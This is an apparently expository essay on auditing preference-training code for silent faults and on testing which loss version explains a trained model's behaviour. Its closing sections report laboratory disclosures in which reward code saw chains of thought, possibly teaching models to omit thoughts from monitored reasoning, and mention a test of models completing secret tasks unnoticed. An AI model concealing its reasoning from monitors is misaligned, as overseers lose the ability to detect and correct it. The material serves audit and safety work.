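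The comparison revealed 17 faults. The most damaging was the use of a generic chat template instead of the one the model had learned, which changed the held-out loss by 0.15. Correcting two arithmetic faults changed it by only 0.0003. A wrong template doesn't change DPO's starting loss, so comparing the token IDs is especially important.

Tran and Dang suggest that comparing implementations exposed every fault, but for seven of the 17 faults, their table doesn't attribute the discovery to any of the listed tests. They compiled the table from development records, and say that reintroducing each fault and running every test on it would give better evidence.

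Agreement between libraries is only useful if they don't share the same mistake. Tran and Dang also wrote training programs in several languages on top of numbat. The programs could reveal faults in memory handling and in the training loop, but not in the arithmetic they share. Comparing one library's results on a CPU and a GPU is also a weak test of its formulas. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which this comparison missed 30 of 31 silent bugs.

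#### How large a difference counts as a fault

Token IDs, labels and masks should match exactly, but log-probabilities and gradients usually won't, because different software rounds at different points. A fixed tolerance is hard to choose because rounding errors grow through a model's layers and depend on the number format.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, estimate how much error to expect from rounding. They run a trusted version of the program on one GPU, then again with the inputs changed by roughly the size of a rounding error. The difference between the two runs gives a tolerance for each intermediate result in the distributed version. In their BF16 examples, real faults caused errors about a hundred times larger than rounding did.

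They then compare one training step in the two versions. They can also give each part of the model the same fresh input, so that an early error doesn't affect everything after it. For one fault, this took 54 seconds, while waiting for the loss curves to differ by 3% took more than 4,000 steps and 6 hours 40 minutes.

Wen and colleagues measure noise in two ways, as the difference between repeated runs and as the difference between BF16 and 32-bit arithmetic. A gradient fails if its relative error is more than four times the larger of the two. In their tests, gradients with no known fault had errors of up to 3.44 times the noise, and the smallest error among gradients that failed because of known faults was 4.35 times the noise. The gap is narrow, so the factor of four may not suit other models. They also inject faults where a tolerance might hide them, to check that the test can fail.

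Rounding can also stop weights from updating. With weights stored in BF16 and a learning rate of 5e-6, Wen and colleagues found that 92% of sampled weights that should have changed in a step stayed the same, although the loss looked normal. DPO often uses an even smaller learning rate of 1e-6. BF16 values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.000001 is rounded away. Only weights smaller than about 0.0005 would move. TRL's 32-bit default avoids this, but users can override it. A quick check is to count the weights that change after one update.

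For whole training runs, the tolerance should come from repeated runs of the same code with different seeds. Tran and Dang used only one seed, so they can't tell whether 0.134% exceeds ordinary variation.

### Automated searches for silent errors

Several research groups have tried to automate this kind of testing. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces TrainCheck, which records training programs that work correctly and infers rules from them. For example, a rule might be that an optimiser step must change the weights. TrainCheck then checks new runs for violations.

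Researchers tested TrainCheck on 20 real errors that had caused no crash. It found 18 of them within one training step of the fault's first effect, while tools that watched for unusual losses and similar measures together found only two. When TrainCheck learned its rules from five or six programs, its false-positive rate was below 2%.

The 20 errors include faults in gradient synchronisation, data loading and GPU communication, but none is in a preference loss. TrainCheck would probably do worse on paper-code discrepancies. Averaged IPO, for example, changes the weights at every step and breaks no general rule of training. If TrainCheck learned from runs of the same library, it might treat the discrepancy as normal.

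Jiang, Fu and colleagues detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a framework for training across many GPUs. They compared the multi-GPU version with a single-GPU version that they assumed was correct, so their method would miss a mistake in the loss that both versions share.

Gwardys's library, torchtest2, takes a median of one second to run and needs only a model and one batch. It detected 78% of 2,561 faults that Gwardys inserted into 191 models, compared with 48% for a tool that monitored training. But Gwardys judged that only three of 18 real errors from the TrainCheck collection could be detected by testing only the model. Most of the real errors were in the surrounding code, such as the data pipeline or communication between GPUs, so the 78% is a poor guide to the share of errors the library would detect in practice.

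Wen and colleagues' full set of checks covers more of that surrounding code. Of their 61 problems, 32 were silent, and tests against trusted references were the first to find 29 of these. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that trained stably to the end. These runs used supervised data too, so none of the four studies provides a detection rate for faults in preference losses. The loss tests in this section are therefore still needed even if a run passes an automated scan.

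The table below lists the faults that each test can expose. It assumes that the second library didn't copy its loss from the first.

| Fault | Starting loss | Independent version | Invariance tests | Sampler comparison | Known optimum | Second library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference model | usually | no | no | no | no | if it loads its own |
| Averaging instead of summing | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
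| Wrong β in DPO | only in the gradient | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Padding counted in an average | no | yes | yes | no | if responses are padded | yes |
| Wrong chat template | no | if it starts from text | no | no | no | if it starts from text |
| Labels reversed in the loss | no | yes | only with a training step | no | yes | yes |
| Wrong average over micro-batches | no | no | yes | no | no | if it splits batches differently |
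| Sampling temperature ignored by the trainer | no | no | no | yes | no | sometimes |
| Updates lost to rounding | no | no | no | no | at the same precision and learning rate | if its weights are 32-bit |

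## Testing which version explains the behaviour of the trained model

A numerical test can show that a trainer averages log-probabilities where the paper sums them, but not that the averaging is why the finished model writes short answers. The data, the starting model or the value of β could have had the same effect, and AdamW may have cancelled much of the difference between the two versions.

The behaviour may even predate the training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, sometimes interrupts its reasoning to re-examine earlier steps. Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek trained to produce R1-Zero, and found "Aha" and "wait" in its answers too. Self-reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero's answers, so training may explain the increase, but the difference between two versions of GRPO cannot explain where the behaviour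 came from. Measuring the starting model takes very little work, so it should come first.

### The substitution experiment

The direct test is to train the model again with each version of the disputed component, the paper's and the code's. Everything else stays the same: the starting weights, the training examples and their order, and the number of updates. Each version gets several runs with different random seeds, and these runs form one arm of the experiment. If both arms use the same list of seeds, each run can be paired with a run in the other arm that used the same data order.

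Two arms with identical weights can still start at different levels of performance if their prompt templates differ. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks before any training. It averaged 38.2% with no template, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 0.0% with the one used for DeepSeek-R1. If the two arms used different templates, much of the apparent effect of the loss could be recovery from a bad template.

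Before training, the experimenter should choose an outcome that is expected to differ between the two versions. This would be drift from the reference model if the versions use different KL estimators, or response length if they differ in averaging. Refusal rate suits a change that gives short responses more weight, since refusals are usually short.

The training loss and the gap between chosen and rejected log-probabilities are poor outcome measures, although they are already logged. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. A larger gap did not reliably improve the answers, as scored by a separate reward model, and with DPO and IPO a very large gap made them worse after about 1,000 steps. The researchers also found no obvious relationship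 between the log-probability of the preferred responses and answer length, so explaining length requires sampling answers and counting their tokens.

The sampling settings affect the measurement. Shi and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 0.5 with a limit of 2,048 tokens. These settings are reasonable for judging quality, but the token limit would hide any lengthening beyond it. They also stopped runs early when performance declined, which suits a search for the best model. In a substitution experiment, early stopping could give the two arms different amounts of training, so it is better to save checkpoints at fixed steps and compare the arms throughout training.

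#### Why each arm needs its own settings

Suppose the experimenter trains both versions with β = 0.1, the value used in the paper's version. If the other version averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, the same β has a different effect, and the experiment compares a well-tuned loss with a badly tuned one.

The learning rate has the same problem. Shi and colleagues write the IPO loss with the coefficient τ inside the square:

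```
( τh − 1/2 )²  =  τ² · ( h − 1/(2τ) )²
```

The plain squared loss, (h − 1/(2τ))², has its minimum at the same h. But at τ = 0.1, the derivative with respect to h at the start of training has magnitude 10 in the plain loss and 0.1 in Shi and colleagues' form. With gradient clipping or an added supervised term, the same learning rate won't suit both losses.

Shi and colleagues tried six values of each method's main coefficient and two peak learning rates. They summed token log-probabilities for DPO and IPO but averaged them for the hinge loss, because averaging worked better there. That was sensible tuning, but their comparison of the hinge loss with DPO therefore changes both the loss function and how the log-probabilities are combined.

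The experimenter shouldn't choose settings based on the outcome being tested. If the question is about length, picking each arm's β with a judge that scores long answers higher will favour long-winded models in both arms. Choosing settings that make both arms drift equally far from the reference model avoids this.

An experiment to explain one particular model should run the code's arm with the settings that produced that model, however bad they were. Both arms need tuning if the aim is to find out whether the component matters in general. If the arms differ at the original settings but not after tuning, the component probably mattered only because it changed the effective strength of β.

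#### When two discrepancies interact

Dr. GRPO drops both of GRPO's divisions at once, so separating their effects takes four arms:

| | Divides by standard deviation | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Divides by length | GRPO | not reported |
| Doesn't | not reported | Dr. GRPO |

The two changes probably interact, because the length division applies to advantages that the reward scaling has already enlarged. On a question with one correct response in 64, the scaling enlarges them about eightfold.

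Suppose incorrect responses average 900 tokens under GRPO, 700 without the length division, 750 without the reward scaling and 650 without either. Removing only the length division shortens responses by 200 tokens, and removing only the reward scaling shortens them by 150. Removing both shortens them by 250, less than the sum of 350. The length division adds 200 tokens when the scaling is on and 100 when it is off, so its effect can't be given as a single number.

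Measuring an interaction as precisely as the average effect of one change takes four times as many runs. If the standard deviation between seeds is 60 tokens and each arm has five runs, the average effect has a standard error of 60/√5, or about 27 tokens. The interaction's standard error is twice that, about 54 tokens, so an interaction of 100 tokens would remain in doubt.

### A design for length averaging in DPO

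Suppose a released model trained with DPO writes 640 tokens on average for prompts that usually get long answers, and its SFT model writes 600. DPO often lengthens answers much more than that. The loss in the DPO paper sums log-probabilities, but the training code has an option to average them, and it was on for this model. That may be why the answers grew so little.

#### What each version predicts

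Summed DPO can be extremely sensitive to a preference for length. Suppose a reference model stops with probability 0.005 after every token, so its answers average 200 tokens. Labellers prefer the longer of two answers 50.6% of the time when it is 100 tokens longer, and have no other preferences. That corresponds to a reward of 0.00025 per token. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies an answer's probability by e^0.0025 for each token, and the average length doubles to about 400. If the labellers' preference rises to 51.3%, there is no finite optimum. Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, points out that the DPO derivation does not account for this possibility, since Z(x) may not exist unless something limits the length of responses.

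Real training stops well before such an optimum, but it clearly moves in that direction. Many preference datasets also use language models as labellers, which tend to favour long answers. Malladi proposes length normalisation to correct for this. If the labelling model's reward is roughly an answer's length times its quality, then comparing log-probabilities per token should remove the effect of length and leave the quality. Malladi started from length normalisation and worked backwards to this justification, and acknowledges its weaknesses. In particular, there is no reason to think that the corrected quality scores follow the Bradley–Terry model.

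A calculation with the same simple model makes the prediction more exact. At the start of training, a pair with n_w chosen and n_l rejected tokens pushes the policy's stopping score (its logit) down in proportion to:

```
summed:     q · ( n_w − n_l )
averaged:   1/n_l − 1/n_w
```

Here q is the probability of stopping after each token, again 0.005.

| Chosen and rejected tokens | Summed | Averaged |
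|---|---|---|
| 200 and 100 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 and 500 | 2.5 | 0.001 |

Both versions favour longer answers when the chosen response is longer. Averaging changes which pairs contribute most to this pressure but doesn't remove it. The pressure from the long pair is five times that from the short pair with sums, and a fifth of it with averages. Changing β scales a whole column by the same factor, so it can't turn one pattern into the other. If a real model behaves at all like this, summing should lengthen answers most on prompts that call for long ones, even after both arms have been tuned.

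#### The runs and the comparison

The main outcome is therefore the average response length on long-answer prompts. Trying every combination of four β values and two learning rates takes eight runs per arm, and five more seeds per arm at the selected settings bring the total for both arms to 26. The β values for the averaged arm should be larger by a factor of roughly the number of tokens in a typical training response. Answer quality and drift from the reference model are also worth recording, in case one arm's answers stay short only because the model learned very little.

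Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 40 tokens. The difference between the two arms' averages then has a 95% margin of about 58 tokens. The released model is one run with one seed, so comparing it with an arm needs a wider margin, about 101 tokens either side of the arm's average. With the released model at 640, the possible results include these:

| Summed arm | Averaged arm | Interpretation |
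|---|---|---|
| 900 | 650 | favours the code's version |
| 660 | 850 | favours the paper's version, against the prediction |
| 680 | 650 | can't separate them |
| 900 | 880 | favours neither, so the cause lies elsewhere |

If the saved configuration proves that the run used averaging, a match with the summed arm, as in the second row, means that the reconstruction got something else wrong, perhaps the data or the reference model. The first row shows that averaging is enough to produce the behaviour under these conditions, but it isn't final proof, because another change might also produce 640 tokens.

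As a control to help catch such mistakes, the experimenter can repeat both arms using only pairs whose two responses have the same length. Averaging then leaves the direction of each pair's gradient unchanged, and in the simple model the pressure on stopping is zero for both versions, so the arms should finish with similar answer lengths. If a large gap remains, the two programs probably differ in some other way.

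### Cheaper evidence from gradients and short runs

Few auditors can afford 26 training runs. A much cheaper check is to compute both versions' gradients on the same real batches and measure the angle between them:

```
cos(angle) = g_paper · g_code / ( ‖g_paper‖ · ‖g_code‖ )
```

The angle between the gradients from summing and from averaging depends on how much the two responses differ in length. If token gradients are equally large and unrelated, the cosine for one pair is 2√(n_w·n_l)/(n_w + n_l), where n_w and n_l are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and rejected responses. The angle is then about 19 degrees for responses of 200 and 100 tokens, and 55 degrees for 1,000 and 100. Real token gradients are related, so the angle has to be measured. Because AdamW rescales each weight's gradient separately, the angle between the resulting weight changes is more informative than the angle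 between raw gradients.

A small angle doesn't prove that the discrepancy is harmless. Doubling β in DPO leaves the direction of the first gradient unchanged, so the angle is zero, but the optimal policy is different. A discrepancy that produces a large angle may have little effect if the differences change direction from batch to batch and mostly average out. Measuring the angle on many batches and at several checkpoints helps, but all the checkpoints come from a run that used only one of the versions.

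A more useful test is whether the difference between the two versions would change the behaviour. The auditor computes the gradient of the log-probability of ending an answer, then takes its dot product with each version's weight change. This estimates how much one update makes the model more or less likely to stop. If the two versions give the same figure across many batches, the difference in averaging is a less plausible explanation for the length of the model's answers. But the estimate holds only for small updates, and it can miss effects that build up as the model starts writing different text.

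Short runs can show that two versions soon produce different results, and how large the difference is compared with the variation between seeds, but they can't rule out a difference that appears later. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, a 500-step run would have ended before the decline in DPO and IPO. Short runs can also make a method that learns faster look like a better one.

### Released weights without their training code

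If the weights are public but the training code is missing or the version used is unknown, an auditor can still compute log-ratios between the released model and each candidate reference, such as the base model, the SFT model or an earlier preference-trained checkpoint.

IPO leaves the clearest evidence because its loss sets a target for the gap. If the developer summed log-probabilities at β = 0.1, the summed gap h on the training pairs should be near 5 regardless of response length. If the developer averaged them at β = 10, the target is 0.05 per token, so h should be near 5 for a pair of 100-token responses and 50 for a pair of 1,000-token responses. Plotting h against length would distinguish the two versions if training got close to its target. The same plot can help identify the reference model. If the model was trained with summed log-probabilities, the gaps should cluster around one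 value when computed with the correct reference model. A wrong reference model would spread them out because it adds a different error to each pair.

This requires the original training pairs and chat template. The candidate closest to the released model may not be the reference, because training can start from one model and measure drift from another.

DPO leaves a much less distinctive trace, as several histories can produce the same log-ratios:

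- The optimal policy depends on the reward divided by β, so doubling both changes nothing.
- At their optima, two rounds of DPO with an updated reference are equivalent to one round at half the β.
- PPO with the KL penalty in its reward has the same optimum as DPO.
- Malladi's assumption supplies a fourth case. If labels follow length times quality, summed DPO gives two equally long responses a gap proportional to their length. Averaged DPO gives the same gap if the labels follow quality alone.

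Early stopping adds more possible explanations, since a half-finished run with a low β can resemble a finished one with a high β. Examining the weights can therefore rule out some explanations, but it rarely identifies one loss. Published research on auditing models for hidden objectives addresses the related problem of what a model has learned to pursue. A successful audit wouldn't reveal whether the training code summed or averaged, because both can lead to the same learned goal.

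### Closed models and disclosures by laboratories

Outsiders can measure how long a closed model's answers are and how often it refuses. They usually have neither the reference model nor the training pairs, so they can't compute the log-ratios. What they know about the training comes from the developer's description.

Recent disclosures about the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, show that such descriptions can be unintentionally wrong. Developers want to read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If the reward depends on the reasoning, the model may learn to make it look good, so several laboratories try to keep it away from the software that computes rewards. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the document describing Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that the company had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

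In an April 2026 report on the risks of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to chains of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases, preference models, which score responses, had access to the reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Separately, filters with access to the chain of thought had selected some of the supervised data.

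Anthropic wrote that it didn't know whether the error had significantly changed the model's reasoning. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model solved them just as well, so it wasn't relying on information encoded in the exact wording. But that test can't show whether the model had learned to omit some of its thoughts. The passages on the error don't explain how staff found it.

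The August report revised the figures. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes them from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026):

| Model | Episodes trained on with leaked reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than in April, perhaps because it counts only episodes used in training. But the list of affected models is longer, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had found more leaks after believing almost all of them were gone. According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic now thinks the leak made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. The evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret task unnoticed.

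#### A loss mask that taught the wrong lesson

The August report also describes an error much closer to the ones in preference-training code. Anthropic had built a supervised dataset in which the model's earlier turns contained bad behaviour that someone had written for it, and a later turn admitted that behaviour. The model was supposed to learn only from the admission. A bug gave all of the model's turns a weight of 1, so training taught the bad behaviour as well.

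When researchers started the model's response with harmful text, the model went along with it about twice as often as Mythos Preview had at a comparable stage. Fixing the bug largely corrected this, and Anthropic restarted training from before the faulty dataset for the final models. The repair works like a small substitution experiment in which the mask is the component changed and the outcome is one the bug should affect directly. It is stronger evidence than the comparison with Mythos Preview, which was a different model.

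#### What one laboratory's rerun could establish

OpenAI used an automated system to search past training runs for graders that could see the chain of thought, and found a similar leak. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's evidence. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts. OpenAI compared graders that could and couldn't see the reasoning and found no clear difference in their scores. Its measure of how well the reasoning could be monitored also stayed fairly constant during the affected stages.

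OpenAI repeated the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the monitoring score unaffected. Repeating the training is the more direct test, but OpenAI did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research largely accepted OpenAI's conclusion but identified an effect that these tests could miss. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowered the score only in those. That would be 15 rollouts in a million (the review gives ten times that because of a multiplication error). The average scores would hardly change, yet the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. Two graders with slightly different instructions may disagree about 3% of the time even if seeing the reasoning has no effect, so comparing them can't rule out a 1% effect from seeing it.

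Whether so little pressure could matter depends on how much reinforcement learning the model received, which OpenAI kept confidential. OpenAI reported experiments in which similar pressure did not change several properties of a model's reasoning, and all but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had. Those properties did not include the tendency to mention dangerous goals. An outcome chosen because it is easy to score can miss the behaviour that made the discrepancy worrying.

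### What outside assessors would need

Reading the developer's report is not enough to check whether training matched its description. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report for METR, a non-profit evaluator. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of that report, so they would have had little chance of noticing if it had described the training incorrectly. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and they kept their conclusions. METR's earlier access for Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) had a similar limit. METR could read the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, which let it judge the redactions but not the training code.

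Assessors would first need the exact inputs to the reward code, which correspond to the tokens and masks in a DPO audit. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests reading 100 random inputs. If 8% of episodes leak, 100 inputs would almost certainly include at least one leak. At 0.2%, the figure for Opus 4.6, the chance would be only about 18%, and raising it to 95% would require reading about 1,500 inputs. An earlier leak in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training, so a random sample of the whole run would probably miss it.

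Redwood Research also proposes an automated test that can cover far more episodes. It changes only the reasoning in a rollout and checks whether the reward changes. This detects a leak wherever the reasoning affects the score, and nobody has to read the code that passes the reasoning along. If the grader's scores for the same text vary between readings, the assessor has to measure that variation too.

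To judge the consequences, assessors would also need the resolved settings, the amount of training affected and checkpoints from before and after that training. With the earlier checkpoint, they could ask the laboratory to repeat the affected stage with the reasoning hidden, using several seeds and an outcome they had chosen themselves. This could be very expensive for a frontier model. A smaller model would be cheaper but might never produce the rare thoughts that the leak could have taught the larger one to hide.
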